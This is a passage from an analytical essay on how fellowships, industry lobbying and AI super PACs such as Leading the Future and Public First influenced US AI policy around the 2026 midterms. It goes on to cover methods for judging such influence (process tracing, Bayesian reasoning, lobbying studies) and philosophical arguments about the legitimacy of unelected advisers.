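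Horizon says it accepts no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs. This policy excludes donations from AI companies but not from their founders or shareholders. Zwetsloot said that Horizon also refuses donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. That rule would exclude a donor who asked for a particular bill, but not one who made no requests, wanted stricter AI rules and believed that well-informed officials would adopt them.

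### Politico's investigation

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Summarising the investigation in Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) wrote that the foundation was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Critics said that its network drew attention to distant catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing. The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that Open Philanthropy wanted the government to license AI developers, which would protect a few large companies in the foundation's own network because only they could meet the requirements. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

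Its spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. According to The New American, a conservative magazine relaying Politico's account, he said Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to the foundation, before they could set up their own legal entity. He denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy the following month that the relationship had been "really hands-off" from the beginning.

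These replies answer the charge that the foundation gave orders, but a funder can have influence without giving orders if a programme attracts people who already agree with it. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology. A source close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that fellows held a wide range of views, based on socialising with them. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation, which is better evidence of a range of views.

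Horizon publishes profiles of its fellows and where they worked, so "covertly" was too strong a word for the programme itself. Congress has not created the licensing regime that Raji feared, and the executive order of June 2026 explicitly ruled out a mandatory licence. If fellows pushed for licensing, they have had little success so far.

### What difference a fellow makes

The Washington Examiner's best example of possible influence is the GAIN AI Act, which the Republican senator Jim Banks introduced in August 2025. It would have given American buyers of the most advanced chips priority over foreign ones. Many effective altruists favour limits on chip exports to China, and Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. The Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress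 left it out of the final version.

Banks may well have wanted such a bill anyway. His office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's had already written joint letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China, though Banks's office was hosting the fellow then too. Fellows and hosts choose each other, so a fellow interested in export controls is likely to join a politician who shares that interest.

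Suppose that 28 of 100 offices already favour export controls. Each has a 60% chance of sponsoring a bill, compared with 10% for each other office. Ten offices host fellows, eight of which favour the controls. Even if the fellows have no effect, those ten offices can expect to sponsor 8 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.1 = 5 bills, a rate of 50%. The 90 offices without fellows can expect to sponsor 20 × 0.6 + 70 × 0.1 = 19 bills, a rate of 21%. A reporter who compared the two groups would find that offices with fellows sponsored bills more than twice as often.

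A fellow paid by an outside funder is an unusually literal case of what Hall and Deardorff called a legislative subsidy, because the office gets a full-time worker for free. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows who had worked for Republicans in Congress and six who had worked for Democrats. That split is consistent with offices in both parties finding fellows useful, but it doesn't rule out that fellows also change the minds of the people they work for.

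Donors mostly judge the programme by its fellows' careers. Founders Pledge's evaluation for donors, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, found that every fellow who had finished was still working in policy or public service, but Founders Pledge considered it too early to judge how much the fellowship had changed their careers. The share is now over 90%, according to the notice for 2027, though some of these people would probably have found such jobs anyway. Horizon no longer pays those who stay on as permanent staff, so any influence the programme has through them is even harder to trace.

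### Industry's people and money

AI companies have more money than Horizon and use some of the same methods. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules towards its own interests at the public's expense. The channels of influence they named included agenda setting (15 experts), advocacy (13), influence over academic research (10), companies' control of information (9), the high status of people in the industry (7) and influence through the media (7).

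These numbers show how many experts thought of a channel, but they don't measure how well it works. Still, later events fit the experts' most common answer. In spring 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic commented confidentially on the wording of Trump's executive order before most people knew it existed.

Companies have also helped pay for fellows. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting a programme of the American Association for the Advancement of Science that placed AI fellows in Senate offices. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, had complained that through Horizon the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". His description fits the association's programme better, since companies helped pay for it. The association could defend itself much as Horizon did, by pointing out that it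 ran the programme and that the fellows worked for their hosts.

Some executives have advised the government without leaving their companies. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time reserve officers, including the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir, and OpenAI's head of product. The Army named them publicly, but their employers had a much more direct financial interest in military technology than Horizon's donors have in export controls.

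Former employees of AI companies work in government on both sides of the argument about regulation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, came from Scale AI. Paul Christiano, who contributed much of ARC Evals' template, had worked at OpenAI and became head of AI safety at a government institute in 2024. Several Horizon fellows had also worked for large AI companies. Zwetsloot pointed out that such people can be quite critical of their old employers, as Christiano's support for compulsory safety policies shows. A former job is therefore weak evidence of what people will recommend, though their old colleagues may still find it easier to get a meeting with them.

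Money for research can influence policy before anyone writes a bill. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists in a fund of more than $10 million for outside research on AI safety. Researchers who depend on companies for grants or access to models have a reason to avoid questions those companies would dislike. Think tanks without company money also want to affect policy. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, who once advised Horizon, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" export controls and a forthcoming executive action. He had an interest in telling his staff that their work mattered, and "informed" could describe either a minor or a central contribution.

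### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. It must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. The model for the AI industry was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as collecting a huge sum, punishing candidates who want unwelcome regulation and giving money to potential allies in both parties.

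Leading the Future started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors.

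Public First followed some months later to oppose Leading the Future and support stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and the company gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on electioneering. Such a condition may have little effect if the gift lets a group move other money from public education to elections.

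| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| **Reported spending** | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| **Candidates for Congress who won** | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| **Bores primary** | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The spending totals and results come from a news agency report that NDTV Profit published after the election. Stan cites a tracker that counted only $79 million from all AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races. The networks' own totals probably include other costs and spending on state elections.

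The public record of donors also has gaps. Leading the Future has a nonprofit arm that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors (HR NEWS, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, 2026). Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to findings by Sledge reported in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that these transfers broke disclosure rules.

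### Win rates and safe seats

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%. These rates are very weak evidence of either network's influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) thinks that such groups give small sums to near-certain winners to buy or reward loyalty and to improve their own win rates.

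Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without its help and the other eight each had a 50% chance. The expected number of wins without its spending would be 40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.5 = 42, and 41 of its candidates won. If each of Public First's 17 candidates had a 50% chance without its help, the expected number would be 8.5, and ten won. Public First would then have done slightly better relative to expectations despite its lower win rate, though luck could easily explain both differences.

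White found that the side backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. But her count combines AI groups that often had opposing goals, and the largest loss by far was the crypto industry's $64 million in Ohio. One of the two clear wins was in Colorado, where Public First helped Manny Rutinel, an architect of the state's AI law, unseat a Republican, a result that Leading the Future probably did not welcome.

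A district that is safe in November can still have a close primary, and the winner of that primary is almost certain to go to Congress. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The group thought money was more effective there, both in making candidates known and in shaping their approach to AI. Primaries are therefore a better place to look for the group's influence than its November win rate.

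A candidate may win and still oppose a policy the donor wants. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governor's race, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Public First backed candidates whose views were easier to predict. It gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 and won a seat in the House of Representatives. Wiener will have a vote on federal AI law, but he held his views on AI long before Public First existed.

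### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-authored the RAISE Act. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, where the Democratic primary in June mattered more than the general election. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

Bores lost even though his supporters outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, so spending totals alone do not explain the result. He might have lost without the group's attack, or lost by more without Public First's help. Leading the Future could still present the loss as proof that it can end a career.

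The two networks also reacted to each other, which affects how Dahl's measure applies. Suppose Bores would have won with probability 0.30 if neither had spent anything, 0.45 with only Public First's support, and 0.35 with both the support and the attack. The attack lowered his chance by 0.10 if Public First would have spent its $15 million anyway, but raised it by 0.05 if Public First spent the money only because Leading the Future attacked. The second case is plausible because Public First's stated purpose was to counter its rival, though it may have wanted to help Bores anyway because he wrote an AI safety law.

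Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did little to remove support for AI regulation from the district. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Events at OpenAI support his claim, though a losing candidate has reason to look for something positive in defeat. After the primary, many employees objected to Brockman's donations, and he backed out of a planned gift of another $25 million, about three times what the attack had cost. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said in October that he would not give again. That month Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

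### The South Carolina Senate race

Among competitive general election races, Leading the Future spent the most on that of Darline Graham, a Republican senator whom Trump had handpicked to run in South Carolina. NDTV Profit reports that the network spent more than $4.1 million on her, while Stan counts $4.8 million from two super PACs linked to it. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, and Andrews became the first Democrat to win a Senate seat in the state in more than 20 years.

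The money may have hurt Graham by giving Andrews something to attack. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, so ties to the industry were hardly an advantage. But Republicans lost across the country, which The Straits Times' *US midterms* attributes to the rising cost of living, the war in Iran and the usual swing against a president's party. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican group with no special interest in AI, spent more than $558 million and lost all five of its most expensive races.

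Kansas, also a strongly Republican state, elected a Democrat to the Senate too, although AI groups had spent only $81,000 there. A Republican could evidently lose such a seat without the AI industry spending millions on the race. So although Graham's defeat is good evidence that Leading the Future's money could not save her, it does little to show that the money caused her loss.

### Whether the threat of spending deters legislators

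Leading the Future might still affect what Congress does if legislators decide against introducing AI bills because they fear becoming its next target. The super PAC would then not have to spend anything to stop those bills. Similarly, the mayor of New Haven may have dropped proposals because he expected the Citizens Action Commission to object.

Suppose ten legislators are each considering an AI bill, and they value their bills at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 points. Each would lose 30 points if a super PAC attacked them. If they think introducing a bill brings a 10% chance of an attack, the expected loss is 3 points, and the seven who value their bills at more than that introduce them. If they think the chance is 20%, the expected loss is 6 points and only four introduce bills. At 5%, the expected loss is 1.5 points and nine do. The super PAC may have spent the same $8 million on one earlier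 race in all three cases, so nobody could tell from its disclosed spending how many bills it had prevented.

Some evidence suggests that deterrence was part of the plan. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) lists defeating lawmakers who push for tougher rules among the goals of the industry's super PACs. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into leaving AI safety alone. She was describing the group's aim, which does not show that lawmakers were deterred.

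Direct evidence that the threat worked is scarce. A legislator who gave up a bill out of fear would have little reason to admit it. New York's governor signed a weaker RAISE Act four months after Leading the Future started, but she was also under pressure from ordinary lobbying, and the legislature had passed the original before the super PAC existed. Researchers could compare legislators who face a primary with those about to retire, who have nothing to fear from a super PAC. A drop in AI bills introduced by the first group after August 2025, without a similar drop in the second, would suggest deterrence.

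Politicians' behaviour in 2026 mostly suggests the opposite. Lasher campaigned on AI safety while Leading the Future was attacking Bores in the same primary, and Donalds endorsed state regulation after accepting the group's support. An NBC exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Joe Biden, predicted that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of those voters than of pro-AI spending. He works for a progressive advocacy group, but the election results give his prediction some support. White similarly notes that Fairshake, whose power in Congress depends largely on fear, has just failed to defeat its main target.

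Supporters of regulation can make threats too. Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, the Republican who lost to Rutinel. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules, spent more than $1 million against each of two other candidates, who also lost. The alliance has said it will oppose candidates backed by the AI industry, so accepting Leading the Future's help now also carries a risk.

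Leading the Future needs to frighten only a minority of Congress to stop a bill. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 determined senators can block it. But the national rules his group wants, which would override state laws, would also need 60 votes, and the Senate has already removed one such provision from a bill.

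## How to tell whether informal influence changed a decision

Researchers can check a claim of informal influence by studying one decision closely and asking which explanation best fits its documents and dates, or by comparing many decisions and looking for a pattern. Either way, they need to know what would have happened without the intervention, as Dahl's measure requires, but nobody can observe that directly. The evidence about advisers and lobbyists also tends to mislead in predictable ways.

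### Why the usual evidence misleads

Participants know the most about private influence, but many have reasons to exaggerate or hide it, as in the disputes over CeSIA's credit and the calls to Trump in May 2026. An official who copied a lobbyist's paragraph has a reason to hide this, and so does the lobbyist if he wants the official to keep taking his calls.

Failures leave fewer records than successes. An advisory group that makes 100 proposals and succeeds with 20 might tell its donors about 18 of the successes and eight of the 80 failures. A donor who counts the reported cases will calculate a success rate of 69% (18 of 26), when the true rate is 20%. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) describes a similar bias in other work on lobbying. Journalists prefer egregious cases, and political scientists often study only issues that are well known or that reach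 the last stages of the policy process.

People also choose whom to advise or support. A donor who gives to politicians he already agrees with will look influential even if his money changes nothing, as will a policy fellow who joins a like-minded office. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, point out that these choices can also hide a real effect. A donor might give only to doubtful legislators and raise their chance of supporting a bill from 20% to 50%. If legislators who already lean his way get nothing and also support it 50% of the time, comparing the two groups would not reveal the increase.

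### Process tracing

Process tracing is a method for testing explanations of a single case. The researcher lists each step by which the supposed cause would have led to the outcome, then looks for the evidence each step should have left. The researcher does the same for rival explanations.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera gave two of the tests their usual names, the hoop test and the smoking-gun test. In a hoop test, researchers look for evidence that must exist if the explanation is true. An explanation that fails is almost certainly wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong. In a smoking-gun test, they look for evidence that would be very surprising if the explanation were false. Finding it strongly supports the explanation, but failing to find it proves little.

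A nonprofit might claim that it got a clause on whistleblowers into a bill. Dahl's conditions about timing and connection are both hoop tests for this claim. If a draft written a month before the nonprofit sent its memo already contains the clause, the claim fails on timing. Musk relied on this kind of test when he said that he had spoken to Trump only after Trump declined to sign. If the nonprofit's memo came first, the claim survives, but other groups may have sent similar memos in the same week.

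A copied mistake would be strong evidence of influence. If the memo cited the wrong section of an existing law and the bill repeats the error, the drafters almost certainly worked from the memo or from something based on it. An email in which a drafter thanks the group for an idea she had not considered would be even stronger evidence, because it concerns the clause's content as well as its wording.

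The relevant date is when people received an idea, which may be long before anyone published it. ARC Evals, for example, had discussed its template with others before publishing it. A missing record matters more when people normally keep such records. If a ministry archives every email and has none from a group that claims to have influenced it, that counts heavily against the claim. The lack of a note about a telephone call means much less, since few people write one.

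### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. Let H be the claim that a group shaped a text, in the sense that officials took the substance of a passage from it, and let E be the evidence:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)]

Before looking at the text, a researcher thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the group shaped it. She then finds the group's wording in it verbatim. She puts the chance of such a match at 0.6 if the group shaped the text and 0.1 if it did not, since the group and the text's drafters might both have copied an older document. In 100 cases like this one, the group's wording would appear in 18 of the 30 texts it shaped and 7 of the 70 it did not. The group would therefore have shaped 18 of the 25 texts with matching wording, so the probability rises from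 0.3 to 0.72.

The figure of 0.1 assumes that officials rarely borrow wording from a group that did not influence them. But officials who have already decided what they want may look for a respectable organisation that has written it down, then copy its wording and cite it as support. If they do this often enough to raise the probability of a match without influence from 0.1 to 0.4, the probability that the group influenced the decision falls to 0.39. Once the probability of a match without influence passes about 0.26, the group's claim is more likely false than true. At 0.6, the match provides no evidence and the researcher's estimate should stay at 0.3.

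The table adds a hoop test, with invented probabilities, to show how differently passing and failing such a test change the probability. Each row starts again from a probability of 0.3.

| Evidence | Probability if the group shaped the text | Probability if it did not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim wording | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| Verbatim wording, but officials were looking for text they already favoured | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
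| Emails show that the group sent its proposal before the first draft | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| A complete archive shows that it did not | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

None of these probabilities was measured, and someone who starts at 0.05 instead of 0.3 will reach only 0.24 after finding verbatim wording. The calculation is still useful because it helps two people who disagree about a case find which number they disagree about. If they disagree about how often officials copy text they already favoured, they could investigate that, for example by asking former drafters.

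Readers can easily count the same evidence twice. If a newspaper report is three times as likely when the group shaped the text as when it did not, one report raises the probability that it did from 0.3 to 0.56, and a second, independent report raises it to 0.79. But if both reporters spoke to the same official, the second report adds almost nothing. When sources are unnamed, readers usually can't tell whether two reports share one.

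A group can also shape a text without changing the outcome, because another group might have suggested an equivalent passage. If there is an even chance of that, the probability that the text would have been different without this group is 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.36.

### Who gets a meeting

A randomised experiment removes the problem of selection because chance decides who receives the treatment. Kalla and Broockman ran one in the summer of 2013 with CREDO Action, a liberal American group that wanted Congress to pass a bill banning a chemical. The experiment covered 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, who had not yet cosponsored the bill. In each district, CREDO recruited about a dozen of its members who had given money to political campaigns, and emailed the representative's office to ask for a meeting. The researchers picked a third of the offices at random, and CREDO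 told these offices that the visitors were local campaign donors. It told the rest that they were local constituents. The emails were otherwise identical.

Visitors met the representative or the chief of staff in 12.5% of cases when the office knew about the donations, compared with 2.4% when it did not. The difference of about 10 percentage points is an estimate of Dahl's M for a change of a few words. The two groups of visitors were similarly likely to meet anyone, at 48% and 43%, so the words mainly affected the seniority of the person they met.

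The percentages come from small numbers, eight of 64 offices against three of 127. Only five representatives met donors in person and three met constituents, and a difference that large would arise about 7% of the time even if the words had no effect. The experiment also can't show why offices responded. They may have hoped for money, or they may have thought that donors knew or cared more about the bill. The emails didn't say which candidates had received the donations.

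The CREDO study provides almost no evidence about policy. Nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and some of them had never answered CREDO's emails. The House never voted on the bill. A later experiment, on public-records requests to American municipalities, found no sign that officials favoured donors. The two results are compatible because officials are legally required to answer such requests but not to grant meetings.

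### What clients pay for

When a senator retires, a former aide loses a contact in the Senate but knows as much about tax law as before. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, used such departures to separate the value of knowing a politician from the value of knowing a subject. They followed former congressional aides who had become lobbyists, using the reports that American lobbying firms had to file every six months between 1998 and 2008. They compared the revenue of the 88 lobbyists whose former senator left office with that of former aides to politicians from the same party and chamber who stayed in office.

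After a senator left office, the revenue of the senator's former aides fell by 24%, or about $182,000 a year for a typical aide. Revenue showed no clear decline beforehand, dropped in the first six months and was still about 20% lower three years later. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found larger losses where the senator had sat on a powerful committee, 36% for Finance and 31% for Appropriations, and no significant loss where the senator had sat on neither. For former aides to House members, the average effect was small and could have been due to chance.

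This is good evidence that clients were paying for connections. It does not show what they got for the money, and clients may overestimate what a well-connected lobbyist can do. The revenue figure also counts the full value of a contract for every lobbyist who worked on it, so it is not the lobbyist's salary.

The researchers thought their results fitted theories of lobbying that stress connections better than Hall and Deardorff's theory, in which lobbyists do free work for politicians who already agree with them. The results are less decisive on that point than they look, because under Hall and Deardorff's theory, too, a lobbyist who has spent years helping one senator loses an ally to help when that senator retires, and may take time to learn what another one needs.

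In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) directly compared connections with expertise, using data on about 37,000 American lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They treated a lobbyist as connected to a politician if he had contributed to that politician's campaign, and as a specialist if he worked mainly on a narrow range of issues. When politicians moved to new committees, connected lobbyists tended to follow them. A lobbyist who had worked on health care might take up defence because his contact in Congress had done so, which is hard to explain if clients hire lobbyists only for what they know.

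Lobbying reports listed fees 8% to 10% higher when the team had a relevant connection, and 3% to 5% higher when it had a relevant specialist. When the researchers estimated how much individual lobbyists added to a fee, they found no premium for specialists. Politicians did seem to value expertise, however, and to be more willing to listen to opponents who knew the subject. Among the lobbyists connected to a politician, about 26% of the specialists came from the opposing party, compared with about 17% of the non-specialists.

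A lobbyist's fee reflects scarcity as well as usefulness. If twenty people in Washington can explain a rule on drug patents but only one can get the right senator on the phone, a client will pay more for the one with access, even if the senator would never act without the explanation. Bertrand and colleagues found that when spending on an issue rose, non-specialists moved in and specialists' fees did not increase, which suggests that the expertise was easy to replace. They also inferred connections from lobbyists' donations to politicians, a method that can miss close relationships and count ones that don't exist.

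### Money and policy change

Baumgartner and colleagues studied policy itself, and designed their sample to include failures. They selected organisations at random from lobbying disclosure reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had worked on, however obscure. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to the payment of social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

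According to the synopsis by Baumgartner and colleagues, 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. One of the best predictors of success was whether a side was defending the existing policy. About 40% of the 2,221 important advocates the team identified were government officials. Looking only for outsiders will therefore miss many of the people doing the persuading, such as Bessent and Cairncross in the case of Trump's executive order.

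Money can affect who wins even when both sides spend the same amount. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and both sides spend $5 million on every issue. Each wins half the time, so spending explains none of the difference between winners and losers. But if one side cut its spending to $1 million, its chance of winning would fall from one in two to one in six. The spending on the Bores primary was partly a contest of this kind.

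The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) proposes that a few entrenched groups may affect which policies the government adopts, while the total resources of the two sides cancel out. A review from the Cato Institute accepts that money does not buy victory but notes that it does buy a place in the contest, and that the concerns of poor people hardly appear on the agenda of Congress. A sample of issues that lobbyists were already working on cannot include issues for which nobody had hired a lobbyist, which is the gap Bachrach and Baratz found in Dahl's study of New Haven.

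The Progressive Policy Institute objected to the study's short period. Policy had changed on significantly more issues after four years than after two, so a longer study might have found that most campaigns succeed eventually. *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, by Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, revisits the 98 issues to check whether the winners are still winning, but the conference abstract does not give the results.

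### Which findings apply to frontier AI

The value of a connection probably depends widely on the contact staying in office. Officials everywhere have little time, and a contact who has left can no longer return a call as an official. The fall in lobbyists' revenue supports Charbel-Raphael's worry about losing his contacts after the 2027 French election. It also fits Sacks's case, since he gave up his title while the president he knew was still in office.

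The results on donors need more caution, because members of the House have to raise money for elections and a civil servant in Paris or at the OECD does not. Civil servants may still favour visitors who can offer them something, such as research or good publicity, but the experiment did not test that.

The low price of expertise is the finding least likely to hold for frontier AI. In 2023, officials who needed advice on testing models could not easily find a substitute for ARC Evals, because many other experts worked for the companies governments wanted to regulate. The advantage of having this expertise may shrink as governments build their own testing institutes and more people learn the subject.

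Existing policy's advantage over proposed changes depends on who is deciding. In Congress, it helps opponents of regulation. But Baumgartner and colleagues mostly studied issues that involved Congress, and several important decisions about AI, such as Trump's cancellation of the signing and Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy, were up to one person or one company.

Frontier AI also involves too few decisions for this kind of statistics. Two groups that each make ten attempts with a 50% chance of success will differ by two or more successes about half the time by chance. The decisions aren't independent either, because the same companies, officials and nonprofits are involved in many of them. An adviser in a government who hears an argument may repeat it the next day to the other three who matter, so a researcher could not keep an untreated group for comparison.

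Experiments are more practical where many people have a vote. ControlAI invites hundreds of lawmakers to briefings and cannot meet them all at once. It could invite them in random order and, after six months, compare the public statements of those it had invited with those of lawmakers still waiting. The invited group should include lawmakers who declined, because those who accept are probably more sympathetic already. The comparison would show whether briefings changed what lawmakers said, but not whether those statements changed the law.

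### Records that would allow a better test

Dated drafts would help most with process tracing, because they show when a passage appeared and what it replaced. Outsiders can compare the two versions of Trump's order only because someone leaked the first. If a government published all its drafts a few years later, with the comments it received on each, researchers could test many claims that now depend on unnamed sources. Participants could still speak freely at the time, though some would probably make their most sensitive requests by phone instead.

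Meeting logs show who had a chance to influence a decision. The American disclosure reports made the studies of lobbyists' fees possible, but they leave large gaps. According to Bertrand and colleagues, people have to register only if they spend more than 20% of their working time on paid lobbying and make more than one contact with a politician in a quarter. Someone who makes a single call to a president need not appear in the reports. A useful log would include calls and messages, and record the specific request as well as the general subject, since a meeting about "AI policy" could concern a data centre or a ban on superintelligence.

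Failed attempts at influence are the hardest to trace because nobody has much reason to record them. Funders could ask groups to deposit their requests confidentially with an archive before each decision and to report the outcome of each request afterwards. An independent expert could also estimate how likely officials were to adopt each request without the group's help, so that a group could not improve its record by requesting what officials would have done anyway.

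## Whether influence without a mandate is legitimate

Process tracing and experiments can help establish whether an adviser changed a decision, but not whether the adviser should have been able to. Even if a nonprofit improves a law by sending a minister a well-drafted paragraph, people who live under that law might object that they never chose the nonprofit. The objection applies equally whether the adviser wants to speed up AI development or restrain it.

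### The objection from domination

When a city council closes a school, parents can find out who voted for the closure, argue with them and vote them out. When a minister adopts AI rules devised by an unnamed adviser, people who lose their jobs or face danger because of those rules can blame the minister, but they can't question an adviser they don't know exists. If they remove the minister, the adviser may go on to advise the next one. Kalla and Broockman's experiment with campaign donors also found that access to officials is unequal.

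The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom explains what might be wrong with influence without a mandate, even if an adviser means well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, the account holds that people are free to the extent that nobody dominates them, meaning that nobody has arbitrary or uncontrolled power over them. The standard example is a kind slave owner who leaves his slaves alone. They are still unfree, because he could start whipping them tomorrow and no law would stop him. A slave who learns to keep him in a good mood lives better but is no freer. An earlier version of the entry, *Republicanism* (2003), describes the dominated person as having "no come-back" against someone else's decision.

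On this view, an adviser's good intentions and sound judgement do not make his influence legitimate. A friend of the president who could stop any executive order with a telephone call has that power even when he does not use it, so critics can object to his position without proving that he changed a particular decision.

Pettit's account allows some discretion. The US Congress lets the Federal Reserve set interest rates, but the bank has to answer for how it pursues known goals. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her a drink without dominating her because he is following her instructions.

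Philosophers disagree about what kind of control keeps power from being arbitrary. On a procedural view, it is enough that effective rules, known to everyone, reliably constrain the power. On a democratic view, the people affected must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. A strict and well-enforced code of conduct for everyone who advises ministers could satisfy the procedural view, but it would satisfy the democratic view only if the public could also change the code or get an adviser removed.

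The objection is weak in one respect, because only the minister, not the adviser, can impose anything on the public. The adviser's critics have to argue that elections, courts and the press should control the minister's power, and that a hidden adviser puts part of it beyond their control. The size of that part depends on how readily the minister follows the adviser's suggestions. Some philosophers also think that non-domination is just an obscure name for security against interference. If they are right, an adviser who reliably gives harmless advice is little threat to anyone's freedom.

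### Expertise, candour and the right to petition

Officials cannot regulate a technology they don't understand, and in 2023 much of the knowledge about testing AI models was outside government. A minister who refused all outside advice would still have power over the public but would use it less well. This is a good reason to have advisers, but it does not justify keeping their names or arguments secret.

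The usual defence of secrecy is that people speak more frankly in private. A minister can ask a basic question about AI without the press reporting her ignorance, and a company's engineer can admit that a safeguard does not work. But bad arguments can also go unanswered in private, because the people who could rebut them may be absent, as White House officials were from David Sacks's call to Trump in May 2026. The need for candour is also usually temporary. It may justify keeping a memo confidential while officials are deciding, but rarely for decades afterwards.

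Advisers and campaigners can also appeal to the right to petition the government, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. A ban on unsolicited advice would silence people like Szilard as well as corporate lobbyists. Disclosure is a smaller burden than a ban, and in *United States v. Harriss* (1954) the Supreme Court upheld a law that made paid lobbyists register. Four years later, in *NAACP v. Alabama*, it stopped the state from forcing the NAACP to hand over its membership list, which would have exposed members to reprisals. Together the two cases suggest a reasonable distinction between ordinary members of an unpopular group, who have a strong claim to anonymity, and people with direct access to a president, who need it much less.

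A venture capitalist and a nurse have the same right to petition the government, though only the venture capitalist is likely to have the president's phone number. That right does not entitle either of them to be heard before everyone else.

### When officeholders do not check what they sign

The most important reply is that someone accountable still makes the decision. A minister may reject any advice, and voters can punish her if she follows bad advice. If she examines the advice she receives, her advisers only inform her judgement, and it is hard to see how they dominate anyone.

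*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes a case in which this reply seems to fail. In 1380 the first emperor of China's Ming dynasty abolished the post of prime minister to hold all executive power himself. He and his successors could not keep up with the documents, so secretaries began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each one. Only the emperor could approve a reply, in red ink. But the dynasty's official history records that the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed. Approving a draft took a stroke of the brush, while rejecting it meant working through the problem again and writing another reply.

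The secretaries had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. However, one sentence in a chronicle is weak evidence, and a ruler who approves most proposals may still be judging them himself. The secretaries may have proposed only what they expected the emperor to want.

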